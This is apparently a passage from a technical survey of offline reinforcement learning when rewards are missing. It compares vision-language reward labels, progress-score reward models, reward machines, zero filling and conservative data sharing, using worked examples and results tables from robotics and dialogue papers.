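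Each "clip" is a single image, so there is no total reward to divide among steps, but the reward can depend only on what that image shows.

The table gives success rates in percent on two simulated robot-arm tasks, with three training runs for each result.

| Task and data | Cloning | Same reward everywhere | Vision-language labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, random | 4 | 19 | 91 | 99 |
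| Open drawer, medium | 88 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
| Open drawer, expert | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Soccer, random | 11 | 11 | 23 | 30 |
| Soccer, medium | 20 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Soccer, expert | 41 | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The labels helped only on the random data. On the other data, behavior cloning or training with a constant reward did about as well as training with the labels. Shin and colleagues found the same on other tasks.

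Venkataraman and colleagues also tested how well the procedure tolerates wrong preferences by generating correct ones from the true reward and flipping a share of them. They describe the system as robust to 25% errors. This held on the random drawer data, where success was still 99%, but on the medium drawer data success fell from 95% to 52%. On the expert drawer data, the policy succeeded 92% of the time even with 75% of the preferences flipped, so success there is almost no evidence that the labels are accurate.

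The kind of labeling error matters as well as the number of errors. In another test, labels were more likely to be flipped when the two images showed similar states, which is where vision-language models make most of their mistakes, and success on the random drawer data fell to zero. A likely reason is that the policy has to choose between actions whose immediate results look similar.

On a real robot, the task was to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. The dataset contained 485 attempts, some of them failures, and GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images from it. The reward model and the policy used 3D point clouds from a depth camera instead of images. On a manikin, the policy and a strong cloning method each covered about 90% of the arm. On a robot arm standing in for a human one, with its forearm stretched outwards, the policy covered 83% and the cloned policy 32%. These averages come from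 15 trials per method, and there was no true reward to compare with.

The team found that some of GPT-4o's judgments were wrong. It sometimes missed that the robot was still holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed, and once it described a hanger that wasn't there. Its comparisons of neighbouring frames were noisy, so the team compared only frames some distance apart in time.

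Some errors come from the order of the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models on four Meta-World tasks and found that at least 80% of their answers favoured the second image. As a precaution, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. When the two answers contradict each other, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls the images' rewards together, which counters the bias but leaves no preference between the images.

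### Scoring progress from video

Other reward models output a score directly. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts progress, from 0 to 1, given the video so far and a written instruction. The training target is the fraction of the video that has passed if the video is a successful demonstration, and 0 if it doesn't match the instruction.

Successful demonstrations never show progress being lost, so the team makes such examples by running videos backwards. For instance, a grasp played backwards looks much like a cup being dropped. If a 100-frame demonstration plays up to frame 60 and then rewinds 20 frames, the target rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.4. The reward model's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct ranking when it was trained with rewinding, and 0.56 without.

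The reward model then relabels the demonstrations, with a bonus on the last step, and IQL trains a policy on them. The bonus is meant to offset noise in the scores, but it also encourages the policy to finish the task. The reward is the progress score itself, not the increase in it, so with γ = 0.9 a policy that stayed at a score of 0.9 forever would collect a return of 9, and finishing has to yield more than that.

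ReWiND's best-known result is a rise from 12% to 68% success on a two-armed robot. Offline training alone achieved 12%, and the rise came from an hour of further practice on the robot with rewards from the model.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such scores are. Their reward model takes the instruction and a video of the whole episode, and gives a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Since most robot datasets contain mainly successes, they made failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Adding these failures reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 points to 0.85.

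On 2,831 episodes with marks that people had checked, their larger model was off by 0.67 marks on average. Among the general models, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 mini came closest at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, was off by 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used the marks to train a real robot by trial and error, with 20 test runs per result:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
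|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

This was not offline learning, and the difference could help or hurt the robot's performance. A robot that practises will find and exploit mistakes in the reward model that no recorded step would reveal, but it also collects new experience that can correct errors in its Q-values.

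Reward models with better scores don't reliably produce better offline policies. In the Dream2Reward experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a successful episode above a failed one. Dream2Reward did so for 95% of pairs, and *Robometer* (2026), a model trained on both progress scores and comparisons of whole trajectories, did so for 93%. Robo-Dopamine managed only 41%, which is below chance, yet the policy trained on its rewards did slightly better than plain cloning on the real robot. That difference could be chance, but the inaccurate rewards did no visible damage.

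Accuracy figures also depend on the mix of episodes. *RoboFQE* (2026) reports that a pretrained reward model matched manual success labels on 83.3% of 250 real trajectories. The 250 included 150 demonstrations, and if those all succeeded, a model that always predicted success would have matched at least 60% of the labels.

### Asking about one sub-goal at a time

A single image often can't show how much of a task is complete. If the instruction is to visit a red object and then a blue one, a robot standing at the blue object may have finished or may have skipped the red one. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a vision-language model and a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which each completed sub-goal moves the task to the next stage. The vision-language model only has to mark which simple statements, such as "the drawer is open", are true of each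 image in an unlabelled dataset. The reward machine tracks what has already happened and assigns the reward.

The method keeps a probability for each stage because falsely detecting an open drawer would otherwise advance the task too early. Suppose the drawer has a 5% chance of opening at a given step, and the vision-language model labels it "open" 90% of the time when it is open and 10% of the time when it is closed. After one "open" label, the probability that the drawer is open is 32%, so a sub-goal worth 1 gives a reward of 0.32 at that step. If the drawer stays open once opened, a second "open" label raises the probability to 83% and adds a reward of 0.51.

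IQL then trains on the relabelled images, with the stage probabilities as an extra input. These are the success rates in percent on a simulated robot arm:

| Task | Cloning | Vision-language model judges the whole task | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct sub-goal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 60 | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 9 | 9 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 4 | 2 | 87 | 86 |
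| Put cube in drawer, open window | 1 | 0 | 73 | 72 |

Wrong labels had almost no effect on performance in three of the tasks. The exception was the task in which the vision-language model had to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably. This result depended on the probabilities. When Parac and colleagues treated every label as correct, success at opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 59%.

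The method relied on human input even though the dataset was unlabelled. Experts wrote the sub-goals and reward machines for these runs, although in a separate test a language model produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The error rates used to calculate the probabilities came from trajectories with correct labels. The team also picked the best checkpoint by running policies in the simulator.

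### CounterAlign

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most such models learn by cloning successful demonstrations, which don't show which actions would be wrong. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from the demonstrations alone, using two discriminators, which are networks that output a probability between 0 and 1.

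One discriminator, D_adv, learns to tell the expert's actions from those of the current policy. The other, D_rel, learns to classify whether an action fits the instruction. Its negative examples are real demonstrations with the instruction or the action swapped for another from the dataset. Kondoh and colleagues choose replacements that are moderately similar to the originals, since an unrelated instruction is too easy to reject and a near-identical one may still be correct. When they swap both instruction and action, the new pair may happen to match, so they treat it as unlabelled and apply a form of the positive-unlabelled correction that ORIL uses.

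The reward is a weighted sum of logarithms:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

With w = 0.5, an action that scores 0.8 from D_adv and 0.9 from D_rel receives a reward of −0.16. If the instruction changes and D_rel falls to 0.1, the same action receives −1.26. A version of IQL learns values from these rewards, and the policy then clones the demonstrations, giving more weight to high-value actions. Training alternates between the discriminators, the values and the policy, so the reward keeps changing as the policy does, unlike in methods that relabel the dataset once.

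The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks. When only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction changed, CounterAlign averaged 89% success and the same model trained by cloning averaged 90%. When the objects moved or the task itself changed, CounterAlign averaged 41% and cloning 26%. This fits the finding that rewards add little to expert data when copying is enough. Shin and colleagues test policies under the same conditions in which the data was recorded, so their benchmarks would not have shown this advantage.

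Swapped instructions account for less than half of the gain, since a version without any relabelling already reached 34% on the moved objects and changed tasks. On a real two-armed robot, success averaged 63% over four tasks, compared with 48% for cloning, but with only ten trials per task. None of these experiments included a run with true rewards.

### Logged conversations

The same approach works for text if the conversation so far is the state and the next word is the action. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put chatbots online and stored their conversations with people. They then used several reward functions to score the conversations for signs that the person had liked a reply, such as laughter, positive sentiment and similar wording. Training offline meant that users couldn't teach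 a live chatbot to be abusive.

Extrapolation error is severe here. A chatbot can have 20,000 words to choose from at every step, so the maximum in the Bellman backup covers thousands of words that never followed that context in the log. The researchers developed new offline algorithms for this problem. In ratings by 80 users, the resulting chatbot did significantly better than chatbots trained with existing offline methods. These ratings are better evidence than a high predicted reward would be, because they came from people and not from the functions the chatbot had learned to maximise.

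*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapts the ideas behind IQL to language models. The method learns values from logged data and uses them to steer the model's choice of words. It also worked with noisy rewards based on subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which tests offline methods on four text tasks, includes DPO among its comparisons. DPO uses the policy itself to calculate the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the original model. If the constant is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the response that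 people preferred and halved that of the other, the rewards are log 2 and −log 2, and the formula gives the preferred response an 80% chance of winning. DPO needs a human choice for each pair of responses it trains on, whereas a reward model trained on some choices can then score any number of logged responses that nobody has compared.

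## Merging true and predicted rewards into one training set

Combining a labelled set, an unlabelled set and a reward model into one training set requires deciding whether to keep the true rewards, what values to use for the missing rewards, which unlabelled transitions to include, and how often to sample from each set during training.

### Keeping or overwriting the true rewards

One option is to keep every true reward and fill in only the missing ones. Yu and colleagues fill them in with zeros. Romeo and Bagdanov (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imputed Rewards*, use predictions instead, training a small network on 1% of the transitions to label the other 99%. True rewards are worth keeping because they are correct, and in a task where only a few steps earn any reward, they may be the only reliable record of success.

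The other option is to use the model's predictions as rewards for all the data, including the part that already has labels, as Cabi and colleagues did with their robot archive. Their annotators disagreed about the scale of the reward sketches, so the raw sketches would have made poor rewards. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) uses the dataset's true rewards only to find the recorded trajectory with the highest return, then discards them. It trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network on that trajectory. On any other transition, the mismatch between the two networks' outputs indicates how far the transition is from the best trajectory, and a squashed version of that mismatch becomes the reward.

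Overwriting the true rewards with predictions puts all the rewards on one scale. If a model's predictions are all 0.2 too high, using it to label the whole dataset leaves the ranking of actions unchanged in a task that never ends. If the true rewards are kept, an action from the unlabelled data looks better than an equally good one from the labelled data. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays on unlabelled transitions forever looks better by 2 than an equally good policy that stays on labelled ones. But overwriting also adds the model's errors to steps whose rewards were known.

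In the linear version of their method, for which they prove a performance bound, Hu and colleagues annotate both the labelled and unlabelled sets with the reward model. In their experiments, they relabel only the unlabelled set and join it to the labelled one, so the proof doesn't cover the mixture that produced their scores. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use the same approach and also keep the true labels.

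### Filling the gaps: a three-action example

Zero filling, plain prediction and penalised prediction can each lead a learner to a different action.

Suppose a learner in state S can take action A, B or C, each of which ends the run. A is labelled with its true reward of 0.5. B and C are unlabelled. B has a true reward of 0.9, and the model predicts 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. C has a true reward of 0.1, but the model predicts 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.5. An unlabelled step leads to S from an earlier state. Its true reward is 0, and for simplicity, suppose every method labels it correctly. The discount factor is 0.9.

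| Label for unlabelled actions | A | B | C | Choice | Estimated return from earlier state | True return from earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prediction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | C | 0.855 | 0.09 |
| Prediction minus 1 × uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | B | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Prediction minus 4 × uncertainty, at least 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 |

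A policy trained only on the labelled data would also choose A in S, but that data doesn't cover the earlier state. Zero filling adds the route to S, which helps even though the labels on B and C are wrong. Zero filling needs no reward model and can't make a bad action look good, but it also can't show that B is better than A.

Plain prediction can find B, and would have if the model had predicted C's reward correctly. Plain prediction has the highest expected return in the table but the lowest true return.

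The lowered prediction is highest for B when the multiplier is between 0.375 and 3. Below that range it is highest for C, and above it for A. The method also depends on the model reporting more uncertainty where its predictions are less accurate. If the model had reported an uncertainty of 0.1 for C as well, C would have stayed ahead of B at every multiplier, and a large enough penalty would only have made the learner return to A.

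A constant used to fill in missing rewards has to be the lowest possible reward, which isn't always 0. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated walker earns a negative reward for moving the wrong way, so they filled in the missing rewards with the lowest reward in the target task's dataset. Using 0 would have given unlabelled steps a higher reward than labelled steps in the wrong direction.

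*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) mainly replaces missing rewards with zero or the minimum reward, but also tries setting the Q-values of unlabelled states to zero, which is a much stronger assumption. With a zero reward, the Bellman backup still carries value back from later steps, so the earlier state in the example is worth 0.45. Setting the Q-value to zero prevents this, so the route to S has no value.

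### Why learners pick overrated actions

The choice of C was partly due to a systematic bias. A learner looks for the action with the highest value, and an action can have a high label because it is good or because the model overrates it. This favours overrated actions, even if the model's errors average out to zero.

Suppose ten actions all have a true reward of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten predicted rewards will be about 0.81 on average. With a hundred actions, it will be about 1.0. A model can therefore be unbiased over the whole dataset and still badly overestimate the rewards of the actions the policy ends up taking.

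Yu and colleagues express the effect of wrong labels as a sum over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ:

(share of the data − share under the learned policy) × (true reward − label)

The result is the amount by which the labels overstate the policy's improvement over the recorded behaviour. In the example, suppose the record contains A, B and C equally often, so that the behaviour policy earns 0.5 on average in S. Considering only that one decision:

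- With plain predictions, the labels average 0.75, so choosing C seems to gain 0.2. It actually loses 0.4, and the overstatement is 0.6.
- With zero filling, choosing A seems to gain 0.33 and actually gains nothing, so the overstatement is 0.33.
- With one unit of uncertainty subtracted, choosing B seems to gain 0.15 and actually gains 0.4, so the labels understate the improvement by 0.25.

Yu and colleagues use the formula to explain why zero filling can beat a learned reward. A zero label is never above the true reward, so an action that the policy takes more often than it appears in the data can't add to the overstatement. Predicted rewards are likely to be too high for exactly these actions. But the argument covers only part of the sum, because zero filling also undervalues actions that the policy then abandons. In the example, most of the 0.33 comes from giving up B.

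Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. Hu and colleagues tried this on walker2d with labelled expert data and unlabelled random data. The average of ten models scored 18.9, compared with 77.6 for their penalised predictions.

### Using all the unlabelled data or only part of it

More data gives better coverage, but some of it may be irrelevant or badly labelled. Yu and colleagues tested a filter called conservative data sharing (CDS), which they had first developed for data with full rewards. It compares the Q-value of each unlabelled transition, as estimated by a pessimistic algorithm, with a percentile of the Q-values in the labelled data. In the single-task experiments this was the median. The hard version of the filter drops everything below the threshold. The version they ran gives each transition a weight instead:

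weight = 1/(1 + exp(−(Q − threshold)/τ))

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weight changes around the threshold. With τ = 1, a transition 2 points above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, and one 2 points below gets 0.12.

Their hopper experiments show that the filter can fix two different problems. With 10,000 expert transitions as the labelled set and a million medium ones as the unlabelled set, training on the labelled set alone scored 77.1. Adding all the unlabelled data with its true rewards lowered the score to 64.6. Since those rewards were correct, the score probably fell because the pessimistic algorithm stayed close to recorded behaviour that was now mostly mediocre. Filtering raised the score to 82.5 with true rewards, and from 64.8 to 78.1 when the unlabelled data was given zero rewards.

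With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the reward labels did matter. Training on all the data scored 38.9 when the unlabelled data had its true rewards but only 9.9 when those rewards were set to zero. With zero rewards, the filter raised the score to 33.2. When both sets came from an expert, there was little to filter out, and the filter lowered the score slightly, from 108.4 to 106.1.

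The filter relies on Q-values learned from the filled-in rewards, so it does little to protect against overestimated predictions. In the three-action example, plain prediction gives C the highest value, so C would pass easily. With zero filling, the hard filter could instead remove the only useful unlabelled step, the one from the earlier state, because its value of 0.45 is just below the 0.5 of the only labelled action. The weighted version would keep that step at roughly half weight.

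### Setting the share of each source in a batch

Neural networks train on small random batches of transitions. A batch of 256 drawn uniformly at random from 10,000 labelled and a million unlabelled transitions would contain only two or three true rewards on average. Yu and colleagues instead balance the two sources within each batch. With an equal split, each labelled transition appears 100 times as often as each unlabelled one. This ensures that every batch contains enough true rewards, but it also makes it easier for the network to memorise a small labelled set.

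How each batch is split between labelled and unlabelled data can change the rewards the network learns. Suppose about 1% of the merged data is labelled, and an action with a true reward of 1 is equally common in both sets but has a reward of zero in the unlabelled set. The network learns roughly the average label for that action, which is about 0.01 if batches are sampled uniformly from the merged data and 0.5 if half of each batch comes from each set. A pessimistic algorithm also stays close to the behaviour in its batches, so favouring one source pulls the policy towards the behaviour of whoever produced that source.

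Cabi and colleagues' batches contained only predicted rewards, and they split each batch to favour the target task. That task's real share was higher than the nominal 25% because the archive also contained episodes of it. When the target task was lifting, its episodes made up about 21% of all recorded steps, so they filled roughly 41% of a batch. Both teams based their splits on earlier practice, and their results give little reason to prefer one share to another.

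### Predictions that are smoother than true rewards

Predicted rewards can have the right average and still be spread across steps differently from the true rewards. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for putting a cup on a shelf, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. A reward model that can't reliably detect whether the cup has touched the shelf may predict 0.15 for every step where the cup is just above it. With γ = 0.9, holding the cup there forever is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for putting it down, which creates the same incentive to delay that progress scores can create.

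For tasks with yes-or-no rewards, Yu and colleagues trained their comparison reward model as a classifier instead of using regression. A classifier's probabilities can be just as smooth as a regression model's predictions, though. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would remove the reward for hovering, but it would also turn every doubtful case into a full success or a full failure.

Smoothing causes a further problem when a later calculation uses more than the average reward. *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2020) studies treatment in two stages, where the outcome of the first stage helps to predict the second. The regression therefore needs the average of the squared first outcome. If a patient is equally likely to have an outcome of 0 or 1, the prediction is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, but the average of the squared outcome is 0.5. The method therefore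 predicts the square separately, along with the product of the two outcomes.

### Correcting predictions with the labelled data

The labelled transitions have true rewards, and the model can also predict rewards for them, so they can show how the two scales relate. Suppose the model's outputs average 3 for labelled failures and 5 for labelled successes, where the true rewards are 0 and 1. The line

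corrected reward = −1.5 + 0.5 × prediction

puts both on the true scale. It should come from transitions that the model did not train on, because a model that has memorised its training data will look accurate there and still be wrong elsewhere.

Cross-fitting makes this possible without permanently setting any labels aside. It splits the labelled data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, measures the errors on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Sonabend-W and colleagues use it in a method for health records, where someone often has to read the clinical notes to find the true outcome. Their first model predicts missing outcomes from the patient's history, the treatment and indirect signs such as diagnostic codes. They then fit a linear correction to the left-out errors, so that the remaining errors average zero and have no linear relationship with the patient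 features and treatments that the Q-function uses.

Predictions that are right on average overall can still bias the estimated effect of treatment. If the model overestimates outcomes by 0.2 for treated patients and underestimates them by 0.1 for untreated ones, treatment looks 0.3 better than it is. The correction removes this error because treatment is one of the features. The final regression then uses only the unlabelled patients, so it never mixes true and imputed outcomes.

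Sonabend-W and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their estimates approach those they would get if everyone's true outcomes were known, even if the first model has the wrong form. They tested the method in simulations and on records of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The proof assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of the whole population, an assumption that often fails for robot data. In some of Hu and colleagues' tests, the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data from a random policy, so a correction learned from the expert's steps may be wrong when the random policy falls.

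Clipping, a simpler safeguard, keeps labels within the range of possible rewards. Without it, subtracting four units of uncertainty would give C a reward of −1.05, lower than the reward for any real failure. Hu and colleagues clip their lowered predictions at 0 as part of the method, so we can't tell from their scores how much clipping contributes. An upper limit of 1 would not have helped with C, because 0.95 is a possible reward.

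Hu and colleagues also set the size of the penalty by comparing the average predicted reward in each set. The multiplier is 25 times the relative shortfall of the unlabelled set, so averages of 0.5 for the labelled set and 0.4 for the unlabelled set give a multiplier of 5. If the unlabelled average is higher, the multiplier is 0, and the only protection left is that each label starts from the lowest of ten models' predictions. This makes sense when the unlabelled behaviour is better, as in their tests with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data. But if the unlabelled set only looks better because the models overestimate its rewards, the rule removes the penalty when it is most needed.

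## Filling the missing rewards with zero

Zero filling uses no reward model, so there are no predictions to correct and no penalty to tune. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as unlabelled data sharing (UDS). They tried to work out when it should beat a learned reward and reported that it often did, although the results in their tables are more mixed than their summary.

### How zeros shrink the rewards

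With D₀ as the labelled set and D₁ as the unlabelled one, the training set is

D₀ ∪ {(s, a, 0, s′) for every transition in D₁}

where 0 is the lowest possible reward. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on all of it, with no way to tell a filled-in zero from a real one.

If the same state-action pair occurs in both the labeled and unlabeled sets, the algorithm learns the pair's average reward, counting the filled-in zeros. This average is f × r, where f is the fraction of the pair's transitions that have labels and r is the pair's true reward.

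Suppose the labelled fraction f is 0.1 for every state-action pair. Average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.08 and 0.03, so the better action still ranks higher. But if the first action has labels 10% of the time and the second has them half the time, the averages become 0.08 and 0.15, and the worse action ranks higher. A pair that occurs only in the unlabelled data has f = 0, so it gets a reward of 0 whatever its true reward.

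Filling with zeros causes a problem even when the fractions are equal, because a pessimistic algorithm weighs the estimated return against a penalty for departing from the data. Shrinking every reward to a tenth without changing the penalty has the same effect as keeping the rewards and making the penalty ten times as strong. Yu and colleagues drew half of each batch from the labelled set, which limits the damage by raising the effective f.

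More data doesn't remove the error. Hu and colleagues show that the average error in the labels is N₁/(N₀ + N₁) times the average size of the true reward in the unlabelled set, where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions. With 10,000 labelled transitions, a million unlabelled ones and an average reward size of 0.5, the average error is 0.495. Doubling both sets leaves the error unchanged, whereas a reward model would normally improve with twice as many labels.

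### The performance bound

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the return of the learned policy is at least

return of the behaviour policy − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

The behaviour policy here is the mixture that produced the combined data. If an expert produced 10,000 transitions and a random policy produced a million, that mixture is close to random. The guarantee can therefore hold for a policy much worse than the expert.

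The reward bias is a sum over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ:

(share of the data − share under the learned policy) × (1 − f) × r

The last two factors are the true reward minus the average label, r − f × r.

The sampling error comes from having seen each state only a limited number of times. It is proportional to

γ/(1 − γ)² × average of √(D/n)

where n is the number of transitions recorded from a state and D measures how much the policy's choices there differ from the recorded ones.

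The policy improvement term is α/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the policy and the data, where α is the strength of the pessimism. A larger difference improves the guarantee because the algorithm maximises the estimated return minus this term. Copying the data incurs no penalty, so the algorithm departs from the data only if the estimated return rises by at least as much as the penalty.

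Adding unlabelled data reduces the sampling error and usually increases the reward bias. The proof assumes a finite set of state-action pairs that all appear in the data, and it leaves the constant in the sampling error unspecified. It shows how the terms grow, but not which one will dominate on a particular dataset.

The trade-off is most favourable when both sets have the same distribution, for instance when annotators label a random sample of a robot's recordings. Then f is the same everywhere, and the bias equals 1 − f times the amount by which the behaviour policy outperforms the learned one. If the learned policy is better, the bias is negative and does not weaken the guarantee, while the extra data still reduces the sampling error.

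A difference in quality between the labelled and unlabelled data can also help zero-filling. If the labelled steps come from an expert and the unlabelled ones earn little, the zeros are nearly correct. If the unlabelled data is the better and larger set, the zeros are badly wrong, but a pessimistic policy stays close to the combined data, which the unlabelled steps improve.

Long tasks are the remaining favourable case. A policy looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the reward bias by 10 and the one in front of the sampling error by more than 100, so more data becomes more valuable relative to correct labels. However, the sampling error falls only with the square root of the amount of data. With γ = 0.99, cancelling one factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many transitions per state, and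 in most of the hopper experiments the unlabelled set was only 100 times as large as the labelled one.

### Why predictions can have a larger bias

Yu and colleagues use the reward bias term to argue that predictions can do worse than zeros. If an action is more frequent under the policy than in the data, a prediction that is too high can add to the bias, but a zero can't.

Suppose an unlabelled action has a true reward of 0.5, and its share under the policy is 0.3 higher than its share of the data. Before the division by 1 − γ, a zero label contributes −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 to the bias, and a predicted reward of 0.9 contributes −0.3 × −0.4 = +0.12.

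The argument concerns one term of a lower bound, and a method with a stronger guarantee may not produce a better policy. The argument also depends on the size of the reward model's errors, since an accurate model would bring the whole sum close to zero. Experiments are needed to determine which method works better.

### Results on hopper

Yu and colleagues used CQL throughout. For the hopper task, they combined 10,000 labelled transitions with about a million unlabelled ones and averaged the scores over ten runs. The results in the "weighted" column also use conservative data sharing (CDS), the filter that gives more weight to unlabelled transitions with high Q-values.

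| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros, weighted | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
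| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The paper's text claims that zero filling helped in both of the first two rows. In the first row the gain is under two points, which is too small to mean much. In the second row zero filling lost 12 points, but the zeros weren't the cause, because true rewards did no better. Zero filling clearly failed with medium labels and random unlabelled data, where it scored 9.9, against 28.7 for ignoring the unlabelled data.

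The big gains are in the rows where the unlabelled data was at least as good as the labelled data. In the last row, the policy can hardly have learned to hop from the labels, since only random behaviour had true rewards. The table omits behavioural cloning on the unlabelled data, which might have scored about as well.

Zero filling performed much better with more unlabelled data. When 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions were added to random labelled data, it scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards. With 100,000, the scores were 81.8 and 96.3.

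A separate comparison, averaged over three runs, included a reward model. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, zeros scored 78.6, while predictions scored 67.6, less than the labelled data alone (77.1). With medium unlabelled data, zeros scored 64.4 and predictions 51.7. When the team doubled the expert labels to 20,000, these scores rose to 99.2 and 96.7, closing most of the gap. So at least some of the advantage of zeros on hopper came from training the reward model on too few labels. Hu and colleagues later reversed some of the results by penalising the predictions.

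### Results on mazes and robot arms

Zero filling's most impressive results were on AntMaze. The labelled set held ten expert demonstrations, and the unlabelled set held a million steps of the robot walking to other places. In the medium maze, zero filling reached the goal in 82.7% of runs, compared with 17.2% for the labelled data alone and 0.0% for predicted rewards. In the large maze, the figures were 33.1%, 0.7% and 0.0%.

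However, nearly all of those zeros were probably correct, because the robot was rarely at the goal. The experiment shows that CQL can stitch unlabelled paths together, but it provides little evidence about how well CQL tolerates wrong labels. Training on predicted rewards scored 0.0%, presumably because the reward model predicted rewards at places that were not the goal. If it had predicted 0 for every unlabelled step, the result would have been the same as zero filling's 82.7%.

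The Meta-World experiment is a harder test. A door and a drawer stand on the same table, each task is to open or close one of them, and the data for each task serves as unlabelled data for the others. Zero filling succeeded in 56.4% of runs on average, compared with 33.4% for labelled data only, 41.0% for predicted rewards and 59.4% for true rewards. Yu and colleagues found that, on average, about 60% of the unlabelled data had succeeded at the target task, so more than half of the zeros were wrong. They present this as evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels.

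The separate tasks give much weaker support for that. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Unlabelled data that had succeeded | Labelled data only | Zeros | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4 | 14.5 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Close door | 99.2 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 99.3 |
| Open drawer | 0.1 | 16.0 | 61.8 | 13.3 |
| Close drawer | 91.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 50.3 |

(The paper's table of success rates lists drawer opening twice. The order of its rows suggests that the 47.4% belongs to door opening.)

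The two success rates are very high because the door and the drawer start closed in the data for other tasks. Almost every zero was wrong for door closing, where zero filling nearly failed and predictions succeeded almost every time. Zero filling did well on drawer opening, where almost every zero was right. Drawer closing was easy even without unlabelled data. Door opening is the only other task in which many zeros were wrong and the choice of method made a large difference.

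Even the 51.9% result is shaky. Its confidence interval is 25 points either way, and in another experiment on door opening, with what appears to be the same data, zero filling scored 0.0%, against 14.8% for the labelled data alone. Zero filling did better in that experiment when the labelled set was small. With 2,000 expert transitions it raised success from 31.3% to 58.8%, and with 2,000 medium ones from 27.6% to 74.2%.

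Another test varied the share of successes by filtering the unlabelled data. Zero filling averaged 57.4% with 90% successes and 54.3% with 50%. With only 5% successes, when nearly all the zeros were correct, the average fell to 21.4%, which is worse than not using the unlabelled data. Successes wrongly labelled zero therefore helped more than failures correctly labelled zero, although the filtering may also have changed the amount of data.

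On ten tasks with camera images, in which a robot arm picked up or placed objects, zero filling averaged 67.3%, compared with 60.8% for the labelled data alone and 66.4% for true rewards. Zero filling did less well when a simulated walker had to run forwards, run backwards and jump. Its average return was 796.7, against 926.6 for the labelled data alone, although Yu and colleagues write that it outperformed training without the unlabelled data. The whole loss came from jumping, for which the labelled data was already expert, and zero filling did better on both running tasks. True rewards averaged only 781.0, so better labels would not have helped.

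### Conservative data sharing

In one experiment in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a walker had 5,000 expert transitions for jumping and about 140,000 weaker ones for running. Trained on the jumping data alone, it earned a return of 1,575. Adding all the running data, with correct rewards for jumping, reduced the return to 885. Results like this led Yu, Kumar and colleagues to ask why extra data can hurt even when all its rewards are correct.

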